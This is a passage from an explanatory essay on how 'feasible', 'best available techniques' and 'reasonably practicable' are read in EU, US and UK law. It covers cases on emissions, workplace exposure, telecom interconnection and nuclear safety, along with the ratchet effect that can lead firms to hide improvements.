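For an existing power station with a large boiler that burns powdered coal, the yearly range for nitrogen oxides is 65 to 150 milligrams. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such station emits 140 milligrams now and could reach 80 with a catalytic system. The directive's original wording only required the authority to make sure that emissions did not exceed the range, so it could write 150 into the permit and the operator could carry on as before.

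Directive 2024/1785, which amended the 2010 directive, changed this rule. The authority must now consider the entire range and set the "strictest achievable" limit for the plant. The operator must assess whether it can feasibly meet the strict end of the range and demonstrate the best overall performance its plant can achieve with BAT. In the example, if the plant cannot achieve 65 but can achieve 80, the limit should be 80. A member state that sets limits through general rules instead of separate permits must carry out the same analysis for each category of similar plants.

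The limit also needs an averaging period. The plant in the example has a daily range as well, with an upper end of 165 milligrams, and must comply with both ranges. An authority may set its limit over a different period from the one in the conclusions, but it must then check the monitoring results at least once a year to make sure the plant has stayed within the range.

The new rule puts a feasibility qualifier inside a document that was meant to define feasibility. It also judges each plant by what that plant can achieve, but only within the range already set for the sector. A plant that performs poorly still needs a derogation to exceed the range, and a plant that can do better than the upper end must do so. The role of cost is unclear. Authorities must consider side effects on other parts of the environment, but the rule does not mention the expense of moving from 150 to 80. An operator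 could argue that BAT already includes economic viability, so a limit it can reach only at ruinous cost is not achievable "by applying BAT". An authority could answer that the working group dealt with cost when it set the range. The authority's reading fits the structure of the directive better, since there is a separate derogation for disproportionate cost, but the wording does not exclude the operator's.

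Besides tightening emission limits, the amending directive added binding ranges for environmental performance, including limits on water use, and required each plant to have an audited environmental management system. According to *Pollution*, the European Parliament's press release on the political agreement behind the directive, companies that break the rules can face penalties of at least 3% of their annual turnover in the EU.

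Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the amendments into national law, but by then the EU was already considering further changes. The European Commission had proposed "limited and targeted amendments" to several environmental directives, including the 2010 directive and the one that amended it, as part of a drive to reduce administrative burdens. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 25 June, contains the member states' mandate for negotiating these changes with the Parliament.

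### *Poland v Commission*

The 2017 vote on combustion plants was close. Twenty of the 28 member states voted in favour, representing 65.14% of the EU's population, just above the required 65%. Poland, one of the eight that voted against, asked the EU's General Court to annul the conclusions. Bulgaria and Hungary supported Poland, while Belgium, France and Sweden supported the Commission.

Poland argued that the ranges for nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride were disproportionate and rested on incorrect and unrepresentative data. But its first argument was about how to count the votes. The Treaty of Lisbon had introduced a new way of calculating a qualified majority, and until 31 March 2017 any member state could ask for the old one to be used. Poland asked on 30 March. The Commission refused because the committee would not vote until 28 April, after the transitional period ended.

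The EU General Court sided with Poland on 27 January 2021. It held that a state only had to make its request within the period, even if the vote came later. Otherwise, a state that made its request near the end of the period could lose its right because the vote came after the deadline. The draft needed 260 of 352 weighted votes under the old rules, and the court noted that it would have fallen short. The court therefore annulled the conclusions and did not examine the complaints about data.

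The court nevertheless kept the conclusions in effect until the Commission replaced them, for at most twelve months. Authorities were already using the ranges in permits, and immediate annulment would have left operators uncertain of their obligations and weakened environmental protection. The EEB's *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid* (2021), a statement from a network of environmental groups, pointed out that the operators' deadline of 17 August 2021 still stood. Plants that had delayed investment in the hope that Poland would win therefore gained no extra time.

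The Commission appealed, but the appeal did not suspend the judgment. The Commission therefore put the conclusions to the committee again under the old voting rules, this time successfully. It readopted them unchanged on 30 November 2021, including the date that separates new plants from existing ones, 17 August 2017. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 14 July 2022, so the new decision stayed in force (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022).

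Under the old voting rules, the same ranges would have failed in 2017 but passed in 2021. In the meantime the United Kingdom, which had 29 of the 352 votes, had left the EU, but nobody had collected new data on boilers. So BAT is partly a political settlement, even though engineers prepare it. The case also left a gap in the law, because the court never answered Poland's question about how representative the plant data must be.

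### What pooling the knowledge achieves

The main advantage of the EU's method is that it makes claims of impossibility easier to test. An operator who says a boiler cannot emit less than 200 milligrams may be right, and an inspector who knows only that boiler has little basis for challenging the claim. With a BREF, the authority can point to similar boilers that emit less than 150 milligrams and ask why this one is different. The Commission also does the expensive research once, so each authority doesn't have to repeat it. Kaplow sees this as the advantage of rules when many firms face the same question.

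One drawback of the ranges is that they depend little on who is exposed. Under ALARP, a firm may have to spend more on a plant near a town than on an identical plant on an empty coast, but the BAT-AELs are the same for both. The directive partly corrects for this by requiring additional measures where BAT is not enough to meet a legal standard for the quality of the surrounding air or water. Where there is no such standard, a plant in a crowded area can comply by meeting the same emission levels as a remote one, unless its authority chooses to be stricter.

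Revision is also slow. The directive now sets a goal of reviewing each BREF every eight years and limits the exchange of information to four years. The forum then has six months after the working group's final meeting to give its opinion. For combustion plants, another ten months passed between that opinion and publication, and operators then had four years to comply. At the same pace, a revision under the current rules could take about nine years from the first data to the last updated permit. The next review would then be due to start at about the time the slowest plants met the limits from the previous one. In the meantime, authorities must keep up with new techniques and may tighten permits early, but the automatic duty to reconsider a permit within four years applies only after new conclusions are published.

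Industry's influence over the data is harder to assess. Much of the information has to come from operators, because they run the plants, and they know it will shape their future limits. Emission figures are comparatively easy to check, because permits require operators to monitor emissions and send the results to the authority at least once a year. The directive's list of permit conditions includes no similar duty to report what a technique costs, so a working group deciding whether a technique is economically viable may depend on estimates from the companies that would have to pay for it.

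Confidentiality makes those estimates harder to challenge. Since 2024, only the Commission and officials of the member states or EU agencies may normally see commercially sensitive information in full. The national and agency officials must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else receives a version that does not identify the plant or its operator. Environmental groups and trade associations can see the original only if anonymous data would make an effective exchange of information impossible, and they must also sign an agreement. An environmental group that doubts a cost figure may therefore be unable to find out which plant it came from.

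## Whether cost counts in American and European readings

"Reasonably practicable" and "best available techniques" both allow arguments about cost, either at one site or across an industry. American law often uses the plainer word "feasible", and officials and judges there have reached opposite conclusions about whether it includes cost.

The best-known example is section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which governs limits on toxic substances at work. The Secretary of Labor, acting through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), must set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. Congress added the qualifier because some senators feared that the draft required absolute safety. Senator Dominick warned that, taken literally, the draft could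 close every business in the country. The debates did not settle whether a measure was "feasible" if an industry could afford it but its benefit was small relative to its cost.

### Benzene: a threshold before feasibility

In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had no good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million. The agency's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and then to set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage without threatening their survival.

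OSHA estimated that the standard would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. The first-year cost per protected worker would be about $1,390 for rubber manufacturers and about $82,000 for refineries that made benzene. An industry witness calculated that the change would prevent at most one death from leukaemia and one from another cancer every six years.

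The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980, in the Benzene case. A plurality of the justices relied on another part of the act, section 3(8), which defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. They reasoned that a workplace is not unsafe merely because some risk exists. Before considering feasibility, OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, which it had not tried to do.

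The plurality did not decide whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. Only Justice Powell expressly said that it must. The ruling still prevented some of the most expensive results a strict reading could have had, because OSHA could no longer regulate tiny risks as strictly as industry could bear.

### Cotton dust: "capable of being done"

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question of cost a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case. This time nobody could seriously doubt the risk. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and an estimated 35,000 or more current and retired mill workers, one in twelve, had its most disabling form.

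OSHA had set a limit of 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air for making yarn. It expected 13% of yarn workers to develop at least the mildest grade of the disease at that level, against 25% at the 500 micrograms that the industry proposed. It rejected the 100 micrograms that a union wanted because the industry did not have the technology to reach it. OSHA had therefore chosen the lowest limit it thought the mills could meet, and the mills argued that it should have asked whether the last reductions in dust were worth their cost.

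By five votes to three, the Court held that the act did not require this comparison. The majority used the dictionary definition of "feasible", "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already decided how to weigh costs against benefits, by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that made protection unachievable.

The majority supported this reading by pointing out that, in other statutes, Congress had said so when it wanted an agency to compare costs with benefits. A 1978 law on offshore drilling, for example, requires the best and safest technologies that are economically feasible, except where the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient to justify the incremental costs". That exception resembles the British test of gross disproportion. Congress had used both approaches in its water pollution law. Regulators had to consider cost in relation to the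 pollution removed when setting the first round of limits, but for a later, stricter round they had to consider cost without making that comparison.

The mills also relied on the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate" in section 3(8), on which OSHA had lost the Benzene case. The majority replied that if a cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms and a feasibility analysis supported 500, OSHA would have to choose 1,000 under the mills' reading, and "to the extent feasible" would have no effect. But the majority suggested that section 3(8) might stop OSHA from requiring five respirators where one would reduce the risk just as much. An agency that may not weigh a level of protection against its cost may therefore still have to avoid unnecessary costs in achieving it.

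Cost still mattered because OSHA had to show that the industry could afford the standard, which OSHA estimated would cost $656.5 million. OSHA said that some marginal employers might close, but that the industry as a whole would not be in danger. The Court interpreted this as a finding that the industry would stay profitable and competitive in the long term, and accepted it. A consultant had found that the industry could survive even a version costing $2.7 billion. Because the test applied to the industry as a whole, a single mill could not defeat the standard by proving that it would go bankrupt.

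Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, called the phrase a "legislative mirage" that took whatever form the beholder desired. He thought Congress had used it to hide a disagreement it could not resolve, and that the bill would not have passed if Congress had made a clear choice on cost-benefit analysis. He may well have been right about the politics, and the majority conceded that the legislative history was not "crystal clear". But he was arguing that the provision was unconstitutional, and a court that applies such a phrase instead of striking it down still has to choose a meaning.

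### Lead: two tests for one word

Even if "feasible" means achievable, it remains unclear what an agency has to prove and about which firms. The fullest answer is in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on OSHA's standard for airborne lead. OSHA had lowered the limit from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. It gave each industry between one and ten years to meet the new limit through engineering and changes in working practices, without relying on respirators. The court divided feasibility into a technological test and an economic one.

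Under the technological test, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm will be able to meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA may rely on devices that exist only as a concept, if industry can reasonably refine and distribute them before the deadline. It may even set a limit that no plant has ever reached. In this respect the American test is stricter on industry than the EU's BAT, which excludes techniques not yet developed on a commercial scale.

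The economic test requires a reasonable estimate of the costs and a reasonable likelihood that they will not threaten the industry's existence or its competitive structure. High costs alone do not make a standard infeasible. The court considered costs relative to the industry's profits and its ability to raise prices. It accepted that a standard might ruin some marginal firms, and cited an earlier judgment that there was nothing wrong with an employer going out of business if it had lagged behind the rest of its industry on safety.

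The technological test therefore measures feasibility for the typical firm, and the economic test measures it for the industry. If most firms could install the equipment but the cost would leave two or three large companies in control of the market, the standard would pass the technological test but might fail the economic one.

The court also noticed a circularity. Earlier standards had required engineering controls only so far as they were feasible, and it is hard to see how a standard that demands only what is feasible could itself be infeasible. The court therefore treated OSHA's general proof of feasibility as creating a presumption. Once OSHA has shown that the typical firm can meet the standard, each employer must try to comply, and one that fails must prove that the controls were infeasible for a particular operation or for firms like itself.

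The court sent part of the standard back for reconsideration because OSHA had not supplied enough proof for every industry. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) revised the agency's findings and amended the clause on methods of compliance to match the decision. Six industries challenged the new findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) upheld all of them except the finding that makers of brass and bronze ingots could afford to comply. The economic test is lenient towards the agency, but an industry can still win under it.

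### Noise: the same word, with a cost comparison

OSHA's rule on workplace noise also uses the word "feasible". When noise exceeds the permitted level, the employer must use "feasible administrative or engineering controls", such as shorter shifts in noisy areas or quieter machines. The employer may rely on earplugs and earmuffs only if these controls don't reduce the noise enough. In practice, employers have rarely had to install every quieter machine they could afford, although the Cotton Dust case might suggest that they must.

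OSHA (2010) traced how this happened. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal that hears employers' appeals against OSHA's citations, held in 1976 that it had to weigh all the relevant costs and benefits of noise controls. The next year it excused a food company, Castle & Cooke, from installing them. The controls would have brought the noise within the limit, but the Commission found that they did not justify their cost because the hearing loss they would prevent was not life-threatening and in most cases not seriously debilitating.

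The government appealed, and the Supreme Court decided the Cotton Dust case while the appeal was pending. The appeals court nevertheless sided with Castle & Cooke in 1982. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had interpreted only section 6(b)(5), whereas OSHA had adopted the noise rule from older federal law under a different section.

A month later, in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC reversed itself and held that the Supreme Court's reading of "feasible" ruled out weighing costs against benefits under the noise rule too. In 1984, two of the three commissioners restored the cost-benefit test in a case about the paint company Sherwin-Williams, but for different reasons. One thought that the original rule had always implied the test. The other thought that the rule was too vague to enforce at all, but preferred the cost-benefit test to having no majority for any reading.

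OSHA had meanwhile changed its enforcement policy in 1983. Its inspectors cited an employer for failing to install noise controls only if the noise was so loud, at around 100 decibels, that ear protectors could not reliably protect workers' hearing, or if the controls cost less than a hearing conservation programme, which combines ear protectors with hearing tests and training. As OSHA later admitted, this is not really a cost-benefit test. It compares the costs of the two methods without considering how much better the more expensive one works.

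In an invented example, an enclosure around a noisy press costs $40,000, a hearing conservation programme for its operators costs $15,000 over the same period, and the company makes a profit of $500,000 a year. Under the 1983 policy, the company may provide earplugs instead of building the enclosure. Under the *Sun Ship* reading, it must build the enclosure because it can easily afford to. A British inspector weighing risk against cost would need to know the value of the hearing that the enclosure would save, which neither American test considers. The low price of ear protectors was a reason to require them earlier in the *Baker* litigation in Britain, whereas in the United States it became a reason not to require better protection.

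In October 2010, OSHA proposed to return to the stricter reading. It would treat controls as economically feasible unless their cost threatened the employer's ability to stay in business. Even that defence would fail if the employer was in trouble because it had lagged behind its industry on safety, so that a company could not benefit from years of neglect. The test would apply to the cited employer, whereas in the Cotton Dust case it applied to the industry. That difference makes sense because OSHA was deciding whether to penalise one firm, not what limit to set for all of them.

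OSHA had a strong legal case. The same agency was applying the same word under the same act, and its policy had nearly reversed the rule's order of preference, because ear protectors almost always cost less than engineering controls. The Supreme Court had also held in 1991 that courts should defer to the Secretary of Labor's reasonable reading of a standard rather than the Commission's.

The proposal nevertheless lasted only three months. In December, OSHA extended the comment period to 21 March 2011, but on 19 January it withdrew the proposal in a press release, *US Department of Labor's OSHA withdraws proposed interpretation on occupational noise*. According to EHS Today's *OSHA Withdraws Proposed Interpretation on Occupational Noise*, OSHA's head, David Michaels, said the problem needed much more public outreach and many more resources than the agency had expected, and that the agency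 was sensitive to the possible costs. The cost comparison therefore stayed in place. A regulator that has used a lenient reading for almost thirty years may find it hard to abandon, even with a good argument that the reading was wrong from the start.

### Telephone networks: a definition that excludes cost

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, avoided much of this argument by defining "technically feasible." The term appears in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone markets to competition. The Act requires an incumbent, the established local company, to let rivals connect to its network at any technically feasible point, so incumbents had a reason to find that few points qualified.

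The FCC's rule, 47 CFR 51.5, treats a connection as technically feasible unless technical or operational concerns prevent it. Economic, accounting and billing concerns do not count, and space or site concerns count only where the available space cannot be expanded. Whether the incumbent would have to modify its equipment does not determine technical feasibility.

If the incumbent refuses a connection at a particular point, it must prove to the state's regulator that the connection is not technically feasible. If it argues that the connection would make its network less reliable, it must show specific and significant harm by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the ordinary civil one.

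Feasibility is judged against the incumbent's own network, because the question is whether a rival can connect at a given point in it. But under a companion rule, a successful connection at one point is substantial evidence that connection is feasible at similar points in networks with similar equipment. An incumbent therefore has to explain why it cannot do what another company has done.

When the FCC adopted the definition, it pointed out that the act treats cost separately. Congress had exempted some rural companies from requests that were "unduly economically burdensome", and listed technical feasibility as a further condition. If "technically feasible" already covered cost, the words about economic burden would add little. The FCC also noted that a rival who wants an expensive connection has to pay for it, including a reasonable profit for the incumbent. So cost is left out only of the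 decision on whether the incumbent must connect, and the rival then covers it through the price. Safety duties usually have no such arrangement, because workers and patients do not pay the firm for each precaution.

### Medical devices: "as far as possible"

European law on medical devices had the opposite problem, because it used a strict phrase without defining it. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" through safe design and construction. To show compliance, manufacturers commonly used ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks.

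In its guidance on the ALARP approach, the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 distinguished technical practicability, the ability to reduce a risk regardless of cost, from economic practicability, the ability to do so without making the device an unsound economic proposition. A manufacturer could follow this guidance and reject a safer design because of its price, although the directive did not limit risk reduction on grounds of cost.

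The 2012 European edition, EN ISO 14971, addressed the conflict in new annexes that listed where the standard departed from EU law. Because the directive left no room for economic considerations, neither manufacturers nor notified bodies, the private organisations that certify devices, could use the ALARP approach to bring them in. The main text of the standard did not change, so manufacturers could still use it to argue from cost outside the EU.

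Taken literally, however, "as far as possible" has no limit, so without cost as a constraint, manufacturers needed some other reason to stop adding safety features. An engineer can nearly always add another sensor or alarm to an infusion pump, but at some point the extra alarms distract nurses, or the extra parts create new ways for the pump to fail.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which replaced the directive, defines reducing risks as far as possible as doing so "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer may therefore reject an extra alarm on a pump because it would make the pump worse for patients, but not because it would make the pump more expensive. The regulation defines the comparison of benefit and risk in terms of using the device for its intended purpose, which leaves little room for considering price, although one could argue that a pump no hospital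 can afford benefits nobody.

The current (2019) edition of ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer choose among several policies, including ALARP and the regulation's formula, but a firm that sells in the EU needs the regulation's formula. The regulation, like the AI Act, requires safety measures to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the firm is compared against that rather than its own budget or engineering staff.

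### What decides the reading

Where someone has defined the qualifier, as the FCC did, the definition determines whether cost counts. Otherwise the wording is a weak guide, since "feasible" ruled out weighing costs for cotton dust but allowed a cost comparison for noise. Adding "technically" makes it harder to argue that a measure is too expensive, and adding "reasonably", as in the British duty, makes it easier.

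The rest of the text usually provides better evidence. If a legislature mentions cost in one provision and omits it from another, a reader can fairly infer that the difference was intentional. That argument helped OSHA in the Cotton Dust case and the FCC in 1996. Article 50(2) of the AI Act supports the same inference because it lists cost separately from technical feasibility. Article 9, on managing the risks of high-risk systems, doesn't mention cost in its feasibility phrase, so a firm has less basis there for arguing that a measure is too expensive.

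A duty's purpose matters most where the text does not address cost. If the duty is meant to protect life or health, that supports reading it so that small savings cannot excuse serious harm, and if it is meant to open up a monopoly, that supports reading it so that the monopolist cannot easily avoid it. But people can describe the same purpose in different ways. The Review Commission treated hearing loss as a modest harm to weigh against a large cost, while OSHA in 2010 saw it as a harm that the law required employers to prevent.

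A strict reading is also easier to defend if the law deals with cost elsewhere. The lead standard gave some industries ten years to adapt, and the telephone rule lets the incumbent charge for the connection. If a duty provides neither time nor payment, courts and inspectors are more likely to consider cost when they interpret "feasible".

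## Why the standard rises over time and how firms respond

A duty to do what is feasible becomes stricter as firms learn to do more. Legislators usually want that, but it can also lead to what economists call the ratchet effect, in which firms hide their abilities from the regulator or delay improvements because they expect each improvement to become the next minimum.

### How an improvement becomes the minimum

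In British safety law, the standard rises mainly through relevant good practice. Suppose a company designs a plant with a second barrier against leaks and describes it in the safety case, the document in which an operator argues that its plant is safe. When the next company seeks approval, an inspector can ask why its design has only one barrier. After a few more plants adopt the second barrier, the regulator may recognise it as good practice, and operators can then no longer refuse it on the grounds that it costs too much. The standard can rise this way without anyone finding that leaks have become more likely or more harmful.

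The EU's standard of best available techniques rises in a similar way, but at longer intervals. If the operators of several large coal boilers cut nitrogen oxide emissions from 140 milligrams to 70 before the next review, the working group has evidence that others could do the same, and the upper end of the emission range will probably fall. The group doesn't have to show that nitrogen oxides do more harm than people thought.

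Britain's nuclear regulator publishes target radiation doses, well below the legal limits, which inspectors use to decide when to stop asking firms to do more. In 2006 it openly lowered these targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. The regulator itself noted that its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly (Fingleton 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*).

### When it pays to hide an improvement

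Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) describes a manager who earns a bonus for beating a production target. The planner then adds a share of the excess to the next target. An extra unit of output therefore earns the bonus once but makes later bonuses harder to earn. If the planner adds a share λ of any excess and the manager discounts the future at a rate r, the extra unit is worth only this much to the manager:

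effective bonus = stated bonus × r / (r + λ)

If the discount rate is 10% and half of any excess is added to the target, the effective bonus is one sixth of the stated one. A manager who cares more about the future has a lower discount rate and so holds back more.

Weitzman took the planner's rule as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), asked what happens when the planner can choose the rule freely in each period. Their planner does not know how efficient the firm is, learns something from its first-period output, and cannot promise to ignore what it has learned. An efficient firm may therefore imitate an inefficient one. The planner can offer a larger reward in the first period to make good performance worthwhile, or it can accept that the firm may hide some of its efficiency.

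In an invented example of this reasoning applied to a safety duty, a firm has found a way to halve its emissions at an extra cost of £5 million per period. If it adopts the method openly in period 1, it earns £8 million from customers who prefer a cleaner supplier. The regulator sees the result and makes it the legal minimum in period 2. The firm still pays the £5 million, but customers no longer pay extra for what every supplier must do. The firm values £1 in period 2 at 90p today.

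If the firm adopts the method openly, it earns £3 million in the first period and loses £5 million in the second. That loss is worth £4.5 million today, so the firm ends up £1.5 million worse off. If it hides the method, it neither gains nor loses, so it keeps quiet about an improvement it would have made if the regulator could not observe it. The table shows how the choice changes with the circumstances.

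| Circumstances | Adopt openly | Hide | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator raises the minimum in period 2 | −£1.5m | £0 | Hide |
| The regulator promises to leave the minimum alone, and everyone believes it | +£5.7m | £0 | Adopt |
| There is a 50% chance that a rival reveals the method anyway | −£1.5m | −£2.25m | Adopt |
| Rivals pay the firm £2m in period 2 to license the method | +£0.3m | £0 | Adopt |

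In this example, a firm no longer gains by hiding the method if the chance that a rival reveals it exceeds one in three, if licence income exceeds about £1.7 million, or if customers pay more than £9.5 million in the first period. A promise not to change the minimum also removes the incentive to hide, but other firms may then keep polluting at the old level in the second period. An AI company that has built a tool for marking text but not released it may face a similar choice.

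### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

Firms rarely admit to hiding what they can do, so the best evidence comes from cartel investigations. On 8 July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about diesel cars. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The cars removed nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and distances between refills, and exchanged information on how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission found that each company had thereby assured the others that it would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although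 the technology to do so was available. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emission tests.

The agreement reduced the chance that a rival would reveal a better method. But the decision does not prove that the companies feared a stricter law. They also saved boot space and spared drivers some refills of the tank, which was reason enough not to compete. The Commission treated the agreement as unlawful by its object, so it did not have to show how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been.

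An older American dispute fits the ratchet more closely. A 1960 California law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had certified at least two workable devices. In 1964, the carmakers said that they could not fit such controls before the 1967 models. That June, the state certified four devices made by independent suppliers, which made controls mandatory on 1966 models. Within months, the carmakers announced that they could equip those models with their own systems. The US Justice Department later accused them of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and they settled in 1969 without admitting it. The suppliers had no reason to hide their devices, because a stricter minimum would create a market for them.

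### Standards set ahead of the technology

A legislature can also avoid rewarding concealment by setting a standard that does not depend on what firms have shown they can do. The US Congress tried this in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No carmaker could then meet these limits in mass production. Congress had based them on what public health seemed to need, so a carmaker could not weaken them by hiding a good design.

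But the carmakers could still ask for more time. The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits by one year if the technology was not available, so feasibility could still affect when the limits applied. The EPA refused the first requests in 1972. A federal appeals court sent that decision back, and in 1973 the agency granted the year but set interim limits. These were strict enough that most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. The EPA also had to make filling stations sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst.

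After further postponements, cars had to meet the original limit for unburnt fuel from 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide from 1981, while the original limit for nitrogen oxides did not apply until the 1990s. Engineers had also known about catalytic converters since the 1950s, so the law forced firms to develop and mass-produce an existing invention. Still, it seems unlikely that carmakers would have put converters in millions of cars by 1975 if the law had required only the best that each had already demonstrated.

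This approach can also fail. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998. It dropped that deadline in 1996 because batteries were not good enough. A legislature that sets a standard beyond current technology has to guess how fast the technology will improve, and needs some way to relax the standard if the guess is wrong. Every firm subject to the standard then has a reason to argue that it should be relaxed.

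### Why British nuclear operators did not resist

British nuclear operators kept offering more than the law required, instead of hiding what they could do. The economist John Fingleton, who led a review of nuclear regulation for the British government, concluded in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He partly blamed the way ALARP was applied.

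According to Fingleton, inspectors' guidance on good practice is only a starting point for discussion, but operators and designers treat it as a list of requirements. Some even call it "regulatory good practice". The latest plant and its safety case then influence the guidance, which becomes more demanding "with no clear link to an increase in risk". He had the same concern about guidance on the best available techniques for protecting the environment at nuclear sites.

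The two-period example helps explain why operators go along with this. The firm in the example hides an improvement because it would have to bear the cost of the new minimum. But much of the nuclear industry is close to a monopoly, and customers or taxpayers pay much of that cost, while a delayed approval or a bad reputation with the regulator hurts the operator directly. Adding another safety measure is often less trouble than arguing that it is unnecessary, and each addition gives inspectors another example of good practice.

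Fingleton's main numerical example is the dose target for people living near a nuclear site. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. The linear no-threshold model, which radiation authorities use to estimate harm, assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert, with no safe minimum. Dividing one by the other gives the target:

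0.000001 / 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost entirely from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert. Fingleton found that both sides treat the target as an objective to reach, not just as a guide for inspectors. He argued that this raises the cost of nuclear plants with no meaningful benefit to health.

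His cases come from individual projects:

- Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor had its pool for spent fuel on the operating deck, as is normal for the type. Some inspectors objected, citing as good practice a 30-centimetre limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, a reactor of a different design. One of the alternatives was a ramp that required a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design.
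- The same reactor received extra air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, the linear model puts the benefit to the most exposed person at about one chance in 200 million a year.
- The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, questioned the earthquake protection planned for a new building. It saved about £94 million and nine months.

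These examples support the diagnosis, but not equally well. In the fuel pool case, inspectors took a rule from a plant where it was relevant and applied it to one where it did not fit. The operator won, but only after considerable time and expense. The saving at the Atomic Weapons Establishment suggests that existing law already lets an operator refuse a disproportionate measure if it is prepared to argue. The review gives no price for the filters, and its main text does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly to protect its sources, so outsiders cannot easily check them. A much larger figure in the review, £700 million for fish protection at Hinkley Point C, concerns the law on natural habitats and has no bearing on ALARP.

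### From "grossly disproportionate" to "proportionate"

Fingleton's Recommendation 8 would change the legal test. He cited Lord Mance's criticism of the word "gross" in *Baker* and asked the government to legislate so that a firm need do only what is proportionate. The factors would include the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost of the measure, and whether it might prevent "a desirable activity". Under Recommendation 6, regulators would presume that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is already ALARP unless there were strong reasons to think otherwise.

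There are good arguments against the new test. Without the margin, the company in HSE's chemical-plant example could stop at a tenth of the spending, and the people at risk would have less protection if its estimate of the accident's frequency were too low. The factor about desirable activities would also add a consideration that ALARP now excludes, since ALARP counts only the risk and the sacrifice in the firm's own business. An operator could argue that a safety measure threatens a project the country needs, as could almost any developer of a new technology. The 1974 act also covers every workplace, so a badly drafted change could weaken protection in factories unrelated to nuclear power.

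The UK government has so far been more cautious than its reviewer. On 26 November 2025, it published *Ways of Working*, a set of principles drawn up with the industry and its regulators. The document added no requirements and did not change the law. It advised operators and inspectors that if a risk is hard to distinguish from everyday risks, this should help them decide when "enough evidence is enough". It also advised that an operator copying an existing plant should not have to repeat the studies, as long as the circumstances are alike.

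The UK government published its full response, *Building our nuclear nation*, in March 2026. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas Fingleton had wanted to replace the test. The response's annex refers to clarifying "proportionality", so the final wording is still unsettled. The government planned to consult industry and trade unions in the summer and to finalise any change by the end of 2026, without reducing the protection of workers or the public. It also called the 0.02 millisievert target overly conservative and asked an expert panel to examine how the nuclear sector applies HSE's bands of risk. The panel could not alter the bands, the legal dose limits or the linear model.

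The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator for nuclear sites, has focused on how people understand good practice. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (February 2026) announced a team to review its main policy documents and run workshops on good practice for inspectors and companies. ONR describes good practice as methods that are "widely accepted across the industry", so a feature of the newest plant does not yet qualify. This agrees with HSE's older warning against treating what the leader does as the legal minimum. The official doctrine had therefore never required the ratchet that Fingleton described.

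ONR is also rewriting the principles that contain the dose targets. According to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, an announcement by the industry's trade association, NIA, the consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December. Under the government's plan, the new guidance should make clear that operators, not regulators, identify the relevant good practice. This would slow the rise in the standard, but it would also let the firm that has to pay for improvements choose which plants inspectors compare it with.

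### The American proposal to drop ALARA

American radiation rules include a standard much like ALARP. Licensees must stay within dose limits and also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). On 1 July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, proposed to remove ALARA from its rules. An executive order of May 2025 had required it to reconsider the principle.

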